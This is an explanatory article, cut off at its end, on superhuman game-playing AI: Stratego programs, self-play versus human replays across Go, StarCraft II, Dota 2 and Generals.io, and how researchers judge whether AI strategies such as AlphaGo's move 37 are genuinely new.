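| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Main training run | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 chips for 1 week |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
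| Search during play | No | Yes |

The estimates of DeepNash's training time and cost rely on one developer's memory, but the gap is so large that a moderate error would hardly matter. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator that ran on the graphics chips. Ataraxos also trained only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than its value function predicted, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round about 2.5 times faster, and the program learned more from each game.

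### Searching without listing every possibility

Ataraxos samples a few likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of considering all 10^33. A belief network learns to predict these pieces from what a player can see, such as which pieces have moved and which have run from a threat. It trained for four days on Ataraxos's own games, where the simulator has the true identity of each hidden piece. Like the setup network, it predicts one piece at a time, so its guesses are consistent with each other. For example, once it has placed the Marshal, it won't place a second one elsewhere.

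Before each move, Ataraxos plays out about 1,000 short continuations. If it has 25 legal moves, it samples about 40 arrangements and tries every move against each one. The move network then plays both sides until move 40, counting both players' moves, and estimates who is winning. Each move m gets a value q(m), the average of its estimates, on the same scale from −1 to 1 that AlphaGo Zero used.

Simply playing the move with the highest value would repeat the mistake of always choosing rock. Ataraxos instead treats the values as if they came from training and makes one more small update to its policy, for this decision only:

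new probability of m ∝ [e^q(m) · r(m)^0.002 · p(m)^0.02]^(1/0.022)

Here p(m) is the probability from the move network, r(m) is the probability under random play, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, and random play would choose them equally often. If the search values B 0.02 higher than A, which is one percentage point in the chance of winning, B's probability rises to 63%. If the difference is 0.1, B's probability rises to about 98%. Ataraxos then picks its move at random according to these probabilities, so close decisions stay unpredictable.

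The researchers measured the effect of each part of the search.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that doesn't learn from the opponent's behavior | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1,733 |

Without the pull towards the move network, Ataraxos played far worse with search than without it. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against Ataraxos's way of playing. The belief network added about 70 Elo points, but each of the two ratings compared is uncertain by around 40 points, so the benefit could be considerably smaller or larger. Elo is also an imperfect scale for Stratego, because random choices can narrow the gap between strong and weak players.

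### The matches against people

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. If both players had an even chance of winning each decisive game, Ataraxos would do this well less than once in 3,000 attempts. This calculation treats the games as independent, although Niemeijer could change his approach between them.

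The conditions favored Niemeijer in some ways. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could test an idea in one game and reuse it in the next. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, notes that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. The games took place over three weeks to avoid fatigue, and Niemeijer earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. He still didn't find a reliable weakness, but he played only 20 games, while a trained exploiter could play millions.

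At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

Players found Ataraxos hard to read. Its setups were less predictable than those of top players, and its moves revealed less about its pieces. It protected its Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time. It used some common bluffs less often than people do and made others that people consider too risky. Players also said it seemed uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

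### The same method in other games

*Nature* published the Ataraxos research on September 30, 2026, and the revised paper adds results from other games, including Barrage Stratego, which uses only eight pieces per side and is shorter and riskier. The researchers first tested the program without search because the belief network wasn't ready. It won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, although by then he had learned something about its setups and style. It was the first program to outperform top players at Barrage.

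The method also worked beyond two-player contests. In Hanabi, players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own. The two-player version of the program scored an average of 24.65 out of 25, a record for AI. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs.

Other researchers have made search work with large amounts of hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) introduced Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see all of the opponent's pieces.

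## Whether the human games are needed

AlphaStar began with human replays, while AlphaGo Zero and Ataraxos used no human games and began with random moves. All three became very strong, so either start can work, but there are serious arguments for preferring each.

The confinement argument is a case against replays:

1. A policy that copies people learns their habits, which include mistakes and a neglect of some good moves.
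2. Self-play changes a policy in small steps, so a program that starts from human habits never fully leaves them.
3. Some of the best play lies outside those habits.
4. A program that starts with random moves can find this play in a practical amount of time.

If all of this is true, training from scratch may be slower at first but will end higher.

The exploration argument is a case for replays:

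1. A program learns from its own games, so it has to stumble on a good plan before it can learn to prefer it.
2. In a long game with a vast choice of actions, a good plan takes many actions that pay off only together, and random play almost never produces one.
3. Replays contain such plans.
4. Nothing else can take their place.

The disagreement is about what a program can discover through random play in a practical amount of time. The answer may differ between games, so each argument could be right about some of them.

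### Go and the pull of human habits

To compare learning from people with self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on amateur games from the KGS server. This human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

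The self-play network was also the better judge of who would win the professionals' games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (The researchers' main text has this the wrong way round, but their table of results is clear.)

Go programs don't necessarily play less like humans as they get stronger. The larger network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run was far stronger than the one from the three-day run, and it also predicted more of the professionals' moves (51.3%). Many of the moves professionals play are probably just good moves, which a program will find on its own.

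The experiment supports the claim that a program can surpass human play after starting from random play, at least in Go. It doesn't show that human habits survive self-play, because the human-trained network never played against itself. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that, since it learned from human games first and then trained by nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It was rated 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. But Master also kept hand-designed inputs from earlier versions, and it judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

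The 2016 version of AlphaGo provides some evidence in favor of human games. Its search worked better when the human-trained policy suggested moves, even though the self-play policy won more than 80% of the games between the two. But Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the value function, which judges the resulting positions, was based on the self-play policy rather than the human-trained one. AlphaGo Zero later played without a human-trained policy.

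### StarCraft II and the problem of exploration

A StarCraft II program that uses flying units badly soon stops building them. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it would discover these units are good only if it happened to build them and use them well over thousands of steps.

The odds of playing out a whole plan shrink quickly with each choice it requires. If a plan requires ten choices, and the policy makes each of them one time in ten, it will play the whole plan on average once in 10 billion games, nearly twice as many as DeepNash played in its entire training.

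To find out how much the replays helped AlphaStar, the researchers trained versions that used human games in different ways. They rated these versions on the same scale they used in their tests of the league.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, self-play from scratch | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the human-trained policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for leaving that policy | 1,400 |
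| The same, plus human build orders to follow | 1,540 |

The version trained without human games was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. Starting from the human-trained policy made the program much stronger, but self-play from that start added only 84 points to the rating reached by imitation alone. Most of the later improvement depended on continuing to use human data during self-play.

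The penalty works much like the one in DeepNash, except that the reference is the human-trained policy. If people often build flying units in some situation and AlphaStar has nearly stopped doing so, the penalty raises the probability that AlphaStar builds them. AlphaStar then keeps practicing strategies it still plays badly, and may learn to play them well. The penalty added 380 points.

The last addition used build orders, the sequences in which players construct their buildings and units. Before a training game, the designers could draw a strategy summary, z, from a human replay and reward AlphaStar for following it. One reward depended on the edit distance, or number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's build order into the human one. If the person built a Pylon, a Gateway and a Stargate, and AlphaStar built a Pylon and two Gateways, the distance is 1. Another reward compared which units,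 buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Each reward was active a quarter of the time. These rewards encouraged AlphaStar to keep trying human plans, because it could earn something for attempting one even if it lost. In its rated games against people, it chose its own strategy.

This is strong evidence that the replays helped AlphaStar, but weaker evidence that it needed them. The test runs covered one map and one pairing of races, and by a rough calculation they were at most a tenth as long as a main agent's full training. A much longer run from scratch might have got further. The researchers also left out other aids to exploration, such as rewards for gathering resources.

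AlphaStar also somewhat supports the confinement argument. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which is harder for people, and it could target places outside its camera view more precisely than they can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to the human prior, the tendency towards human-like play that it kept from the replays. This made the games against people fairer. But a penalty that keeps a program from forgetting good human strategies also discourages it from trying good strategies that people don't use.

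### How OpenAI Five managed without replays

Dota 2 seems at least as hard to explore as StarCraft II. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted about 20,000 times per game, with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions on an average step. OpenAI Five learned without recorded human games, yet it beat the reigning world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes what it had in place of those recordings.

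One substitute was a shaped reward, which gives points for intermediate achievements as well as for winning. At the start of the project, the designers used their own knowledge of Dota 2 to list events to score, including collecting resources and heroes dying. A program can then learn that gold is useful within the first minutes of a game, rather than from a victory forty minutes later. To keep the game zero-sum, the designers subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own. If one team had earned 5 points and the other 3, the first received 2 and the second −2. Berner and colleagues say these extra rewards were important for successful training.

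The designers also wrote scripts for some decisions that would have been hard to learn. Heroes bought items and improved their abilities in a fixed order, and a script controlled the courier that delivers items. AlphaStar learned comparable decisions, such as what to build and when, with help from human build orders.

The researchers gradually gave the policy control of more actions, and this sometimes went wrong in the way the exploration argument predicts. The program could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never discover the few situations in which that action helped.

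Randomized training games exposed the program to situations it might not have reached by itself. The designers varied the heroes, the items they bought, the part of the map each hero was assigned to, and the health of Roshan, a powerful monster. In games where Roshan was weak, an unskilled team could presumably kill it and learn the benefit of killing it.

The last substitute for human games was computation. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Part of that computation went into adapting the program as the game and the program's design changed. When the researchers trained a new version from the beginning with the final settings, it used about 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the original.

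The length of the games turned out to be less of an obstacle than it might seem. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. For OpenAI Five, which acted every 0.133 seconds, this gives a rough limit on how far ahead it planned:

horizon = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

The researchers took a skilled version with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. It kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

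OpenAI Five shows that a program can master a long and complicated game without replays, but it still relied on human knowledge. People chose the intermediate rewards and wrote the scripts, and the team thanked a player in its acknowledgements for "Dota 2 guides and builds". Such help can also constrain a program. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play. The project also simplified the game by including only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluding items that let a player control several units at once.

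### Two programs for Generals.io

Two programs for the online strategy game Generals.io show what happens when designers remove nearly all of this help. In the game, two players expand across a grid, gather armies and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 troops, but the castle then produces more.

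Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, started with 347,000 replays. They kept only games from the newest version that were not unusually long and had at least one highly rated player, which left 16,320. Imitation learning worked better on this smaller collection than on a larger one with weaker games. After three hours of this training, the program could beat mediocre players, but its play was narrow and easy to exploit.

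Self-play then produced a version that won 68.8% of its games against the imitator. However, it had become too aggressive, and experienced players could defend against it. The researchers therefore added a shaped reward:

shaped reward = reward + γ · φ(new situation) − φ(old situation)

Here φ measures how far ahead the player is in land, army and castles. If γ is 1 and capturing some land raises φ from 0 to 0.2, the program receives a reward of 0.2, and it loses that 0.2 if it loses the land again. It therefore gains nothing by taking and losing the same land repeatedly, and the best way to play remains the same as without the extra reward. The version with this reward won 71.9% of its games against the aggressive one. Training against a group of three earlier versions improved it further, and the finished program reached the top 25 on the public ranking of players.

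A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) introduced a program that used none of these aids.

| | 2025 program | 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Human replays | 16,320 | None |
| Reward | Winning, plus land, army and castles | Winning only |
| Opponents in self-play | Three earlier versions | Its current version |
| Self-play training | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |
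| Place on the public ranking | Top 25 | First |

The new program was first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 program and lost the other because of a connection failure.

Exploration was a problem here too. The generals normally start at least 17 steps apart, so a program that moves at random rarely captures one and has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, where even random moves sometimes win. Once the program could win 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, they increased the distance, and after five stages it had reached the normal range. People had to design this curriculum, but it contained no information about how people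 play.

The researchers also tested whether shaped rewards still helped. After 24 hours of training on one GPU, versions with shaped rewards were 150 Elo points ahead of those rewarded only for winning. After 48 hours, the lead fell to 90 points, and the best version without shaped rewards was rated higher than two of the four versions with them. The full training run used about ten times as much experience as these tests, so the lead may well have shrunk further.

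The comparison between the two programs shows that replays aren't necessary for superhuman play in Generals.io, but not that leaving them out made the new program stronger, because that program also had a different type of network, almost 20 times as many GPU-hours and a much faster simulator. The researchers did not train a version with these improvements that started from human replays. Generals.io is also much easier to explore than StarCraft II. On the largest board, a player has fewer than 5,000 possible actions per turn, compared with 10^26 for AlphaStar.

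### Replays as a guide to human opponents

A program might also need replays to learn what its human opponents are likely to do, a possibility missing from both arguments. This proved important in competitive Pokémon, where players choose their teams of creatures in advance and discover the details of the opposing team only during the battle. Good players guess the details they haven't seen from the ones they have and from how people usually play.

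For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected records of 475,000 Pokémon battles between human players from a popular website. The records show only what a spectator would see, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player knew, inferring the unrevealed parts of teams from statistics on what players commonly use. Policies trained on this data by reinforcement learning did better than policies trained only to imitate the players. The largest reinforcement-learning policy had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen human player, depending on the version of the game.

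The researchers then added battles between their own programs, until human games made up only about a fifth of the data. The best resulting policy had a 64% to 80% chance of winning and ranked in the top 10% of active players.

The choice of teams for self-play mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the programs practiced with teams like those people use. The new policy became much better at beating its predecessor but did not consistently improve against people. Recordings of its battles showed that it played against people as if they were its predecessor. Self-play with deliberately unusual teams worked better. The policy still learned how the game works, and it could still treat an ordinary team as a sign that it was facing a person.

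Grigsby and colleagues did not train a policy without human games, so their results don't show whether a good player needs those games. A program close to a Nash equilibrium could avoid losing on average without predicting its opponents. But predictions help a program exploit people's habits, and they matter even more in a game like Diplomacy, where players need one another's cooperation.

### The case for learning from experience

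*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the strongest general case against relying on human data. David Silver was a leading researcher on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and Richard Sutton developed the temporal-difference learning that TD-Gammon used. Their paper covers AI as a whole, including language models, which learn mainly from human writing. They expect a new generation of programs to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience.

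Part of their case is that human data is running short, and TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes their argument that progress based only on such data is slowing down. But a program can always generate more experience, and a better program generates better experience. In a passage that Turing Post quotes, they predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this with a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from large amounts of computation and learning, with little built-in human knowledge.

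Go and Generals.io fit this account well. In Generals.io, one research group stopped using shaped rewards, replays and a pool of past opponents within a year, and its program became much stronger as computation increased.

The best counterexample is AlphaStar, a project that Silver helped lead. The version trained without human data had plenty of experience but learned almost nothing useful. More experience helps only if it includes successes to learn from, and random play in StarCraft II produced too few. Games are also an unusually favorable case, because programs can gain experience quickly and the result is clear. The simulator for the 2026 Generals.io program can run more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU, and every finished game has a known winner. A program that learned by treating patients or running a company would have neither advantage.

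Silver and Sutton can accept much of this, since they say programs will learn "predominantly" from experience, which still lets them start from human games. AlphaStar started that way, reaching 936 points in the tests through imitation alone, and self-play with continued use of human data added another 604.

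## What counts as a strategy beyond the human examples

When people say that a program has discovered a new strategy, they may mean that humans rarely make the move, that nobody has recorded it before, that it is better than what humans play, or that humans have started playing it themselves. One of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Four meanings of "new"

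A move is *improbable* if a human player would rarely make it in that position. A policy trained to imitate people can measure this because it gives every legal move a probability. The result depends on whose games the policy learned from, because beginners make moves that grandmasters never would. Most improbable moves are bad, but others reflect a different goal. AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Some of its late moves looked like mistakes because they gave up points, but they didn't lower its chance of winning.

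A move is *unrecorded* if it does not appear in the records of human play. Whole positions easily meet this definition, since even two children playing chess will soon reach one that nobody has recorded. The label is more informative for patterns that recur across games, such as an opening, a sequence of moves in one corner of a Go board, or a StarCraft II build order. But players may have tried an unrecorded pattern in private and rejected it.

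A move is *better* if it gives a higher chance of winning than the one people would choose. To check this, researchers need something that plays better than those people, and usually the only option is the program itself or a similar one. A better move may already be familiar, as with the main line in an opening book, which is better than what most amateurs play.

A move is *adopted* if people start playing it after seeing a program play it. Strong players tend to drop moves that lose, so adoption is some evidence that a move is good, although players also follow fashion. Experts of the time were unlikely to play certain opening rolls the way TD-Gammon did, but its way did better in rollouts, and tournament players then adopted it.

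### Strategy and execution

A program can also win with a familiar plan by carrying it out more accurately than people do. One way to tell whether the plan or the execution is responsible is to have a human player try the plan. If the player's results improve, the plan itself has value, but if it works only with the program's precision, the advantage lies mainly in execution. Some cases fall in between. In StarCraft II, a small army can beat a larger one if the player pulls back each damaged unit just before it dies, so building that army is a good plan only for a player with excellent control.

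In board games, execution mostly means calculation. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. If a chess program spots a standard mating attack two moves before a grandmaster would, it has only calculated further.

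Strategy and execution can also compete for training time. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit on how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, it became weaker. They suggest that it may have focused more on refining its control of units and less on learning varied strategies.

### Why self-play might produce new strategies

The argument that self-play goes beyond the human examples has four premises:

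1. Human records cover only part of the possible play.
2. The reward depends only on winning, so the program has no reason to prefer human-like play.
3. Exploration leads the program into lines that nobody has recorded.
4. The program ranks those lines correctly, so it keeps the good ones.

If all four hold, and some unrecorded lines are better than the recorded ones, a program that trains for long enough should find strategies better than the recorded ones.

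Records of human games are incomplete, but what they leave out may not be useful. Many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no program will improve on them. People have had centuries to find the good ideas in Go and chess, and a program may spend much of its training rediscovering them.

The premise about reward holds for AlphaGo Zero and the 2026 Generals.io program. It does not hold for OpenAI Five, which used a shaped reward, or for AlphaStar, which was rewarded for following human build orders.

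Exploration works better for single moves than for long plans. With the settings that Silver and colleagues report for AlphaGo Zero, most of the random noise in each search falls on about a dozen of the board's 361 points and adds roughly two percentage points to each. That increase is usually enough for a search of 1,600 simulations to try the move. But the noise affects only the first move of the search. If a plan needs five strange moves and looks bad until the last of them, the other four have to come from the network's own guesses.

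A bad move can rank too high in self-play because it keeps winning if neither copy has learned the right reply. Vinyals and colleagues similarly note that in StarCraft II, a new strategy that works in self-play may not work against people.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a new move is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the center. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, which put AlphaGo's on the fifth. Players traditionally avoid shoulder hits on the fifth line because they help the opponent take solid territory along the edge.

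Google estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The board had about 325 empty points, so a person choosing one at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play there. Even so, moves this unlikely are less rare than they sound. If all 325 points had a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would add up to about 3%, so people could make *some* move this unlikely in up to 3% of such positions, or several times in a long game. Most, but not all, of these moves would be mistakes. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and it led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match.

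The move was probably unrecorded only in the sense that nobody had reached the same position before. Shoulder hits are common in Go, and the professional An Younggil called this one "rare and intriguing", which suggests he had seen something like it.

It's harder to say whether the move was better than what a professional would have played. AlphaGo won the game, but An thought Lee's reply was exquisite and that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. A fairer test would have strong programs play out the position before move 37 many times, both with AlphaGo's move and with the usual human choices. Robertie tested TD-Gammon's openings this way. DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

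AlphaGo could easily have missed the move, because its human-trained policy guided the search. With C set to 1, the PUCT formula gives an unvisited move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 a bonus of 0.004 after 1,600 simulations and 0.1 after a million, so a short search would probably never have tried the move.

AlphaGo also had to evaluate move 37 as good. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned to do this during self-play, and that it could have gone through self-play without exploring such moves. A second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might therefore not have played move 37.

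### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

Go players know many *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Joseki are a good test of novelty because the same corner patterns recur across games. Silver and colleagues recorded when such sequences first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run and which ones it played most often at each stage.

Without having seen a human game, the program found at least five joseki that are common in professional play. Its preferences kept changing during training. After 10 hours, it temporarily overrated a weak corner move and played it most often. The move was apparently on the 1-1 point, at the very corner of the board, where a stone is close to useless. After 47 hours, its favorite was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play. It later came to prefer a variation that, according to the researchers, was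 previously unknown.

Silver and Hassabis describe the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The corner sequences support this, since the program found an unrecorded variation of a recurring pattern that professionals had studied closely. It reached the new variation by way of standard ones.

The evidence that the new variation is better is indirect. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger by the time it preferred this variation, but it had also changed in many other ways. A sequence that a program drops may still be sound. If two moves are almost equally good, a small difference in their estimated values can lead the search to give most of its visits to one of them, and training then makes that move even more probable.

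### AlphaStar's extra workers

An early version of AlphaStar played professionals in December 2018. DeepMind reported that programs in its training league at first favored risky early attacks, such as building cannons near the opponent's base. Later programs abandoned these attacks. Some built more workers than a base would normally have, and some sacrificed two Oracles, which are fast flying units, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

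Extra workers could replace any that the enemy kills, and they would be ready to move to a new base. They look wasteful because a base has a limited number of mineral deposits, and once enough workers are mining them, another worker adds little income.

Building extra workers takes no unusual speed or precision, so it is a strategy that a person could copy. It is very likely to appear in the recorded games, because many players in hundreds of thousands of replays must have built too many workers, if only by accident. Doing it consistently at a high level may have been new. AlphaStar won all ten games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but this doesn't show how much the extra workers helped. To measure that, DeepMind would have needed to test the same program with a normal number of workers.

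The two professionals commented on AlphaStar's play in general and did not mention the workers. TLO said it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head" and showed him strategies he hadn't thought of. MaNa was impressed by its "very human style of gameplay". MaNa is probably the better judge of whether the strategies were new, because he was one of the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally played Zerg, so a strategy that surprised him might have been familiar to a Protoss specialist.

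### Did AlphaStar invent or refine?

*Take That, Humans!*, an article on the later version of AlphaStar, says the program "doesn't invent its own strategies" but adopts human ones and hones them with experience. This is plausible because training penalizes the program for departing from the policy it learned from human games.

A simple calculation shows what such a penalty does. Suppose it has the same form as DeepNash's, with the human-trained policy as the reference and η set to 0.1. If people take an action 1% of the time and the program always takes it, the penalty is

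0.1 · ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.46

Turning a loss into a win is worth 2, which can easily outweigh the penalty for a single strange decision. Ten such decisions would bring a total penalty of 4.6, more than any game's result can offset. The penalty for an action that people take half the time is only 0.07. AlphaStar's penalty differed in its details but should have had a similar effect. It would have let a program do ordinary things more often than people do, such as building one more worker, while discouraging long plans made up of actions that people almost never take.

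Vinyals and colleagues found that the mix of units AlphaStar built changed throughout its 44 days of league training, which they take as a sign of "a diverse strategic progression". The program clearly did more than refine one fixed strategy. But a new mix of units could still be a move from one human strategy to another, because the human-trained policy could already build every unit in the game and varied its play from one game to the next.

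DeepMind could have answered the question more directly by finding the closest match in the human replays to each build order from AlphaStar's final games, using the edit distance it used in training. It could also have calculated how probable each build order was under the human-trained policy. Without such a comparison, the objection seems mostly right about AlphaStar, because the known examples of its originality are habits within recognizable strategies.

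### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better place to look for new ideas, because it learned chess without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first asked how much of its knowledge matched human knowledge.

They defined a concept as a formula that assigns a number to any chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. Many came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers had turned human chess knowledge into formulas, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

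For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a small formula that estimates the concept's value from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. The probe was a weighted sum, and a penalty kept most of its weights at or near zero. It was too simple to compute much about chess by itself, so if its estimates were accurate, the network had probably already computed the concept. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and repeated this for every layer of the network and for many stages of training.

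They measured success by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training. It began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps, and by 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 in the middle of the network. Many other concepts began to emerge around 32,000 steps. A second training run developed in much the same way.

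AlphaZero also learned to value features of a chess position in an order that a chess teacher would recognize. Early in training, its estimates of who was winning depended mostly on the number and type of pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. However, the researchers found clear differences between how its opening play evolved during training and how human opening play evolved historically.

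These results suggest that AlphaZero rediscovered a good deal of human chess knowledge, but the network may have used something closely correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. The method also can't find ideas that people lack, because someone has to write down a formula for each concept first.

The probes' failures don't necessarily point to new ideas. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search will deal with it, while AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. The disagreement came from how the two programs divide up the work, not from a new understanding of chess.

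### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. To see whether any might exist, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced. The two sets were about equally varied as inputs (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people). Near the end of the network's shared layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%.

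To find concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected. In each position, they looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger or weaker along the chosen line. Such a direction might represent the idea behind that line.

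Fewer than 2% of these candidate concepts passed the researchers' two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then found the right move in others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second test required that patterns from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

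Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
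|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before study and 24 out of 52 afterwards, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. If the puzzles were all equally hard, a rise this large would happen by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and the participants may also have learned that the answer was usually a surprising move, without understanding why. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied something else. The researchers did make such a comparison for the AlphaZero student, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

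A new idea in chess can be a combination of familiar ones, as one puzzle shows. The grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. People have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves. But in one of AlphaZero's lines, the advanced pawn left Black's king slightly weaker, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and continue developing the other pieces. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

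Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero finds such plans because it lacks people's assumptions about which principles matter in a given position. In another puzzle, it advanced a pawn in front of its own king to gain space, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmasters' low initial scores suggest that even elite players were unlikely to find these moves. The evidence that the moves were unrecorded is weaker, because the researchers compared patterns inside AlphaZero's network and did not search records of human games for the same plans. They also relied on AlphaZero to determine which moves were best.

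### What people did with the new moves

In *8 years later* (2024), Lee Sedol describes how Go players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect of superhuman programs on professional play in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice.

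The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Unrecorded moves also became more common and became associated with better decisions. One would expect this if players had given up some traditional habits and found something better.

The study compares play before and after the programs arrived, so other changes in how professionals train could explain part of the improvement. The measure of quality also favors players who memorize a program's openings, because a similar program judges the moves. This is a reasonable standard, since such programs easily beat professionals, but it doesn't measure how much the players understood. A move that was new to the human records may also have been one the player had seen a program make.

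## How programs are tested before and during matches with people

A new strategy is of little use if it works only against the program that produced it, so designers eventually have to test a program against opponents from outside its training. They usually start with copies of the program, which are always available, and work up to outside opponents in stages, because a world champion may agree to play only five games.

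| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
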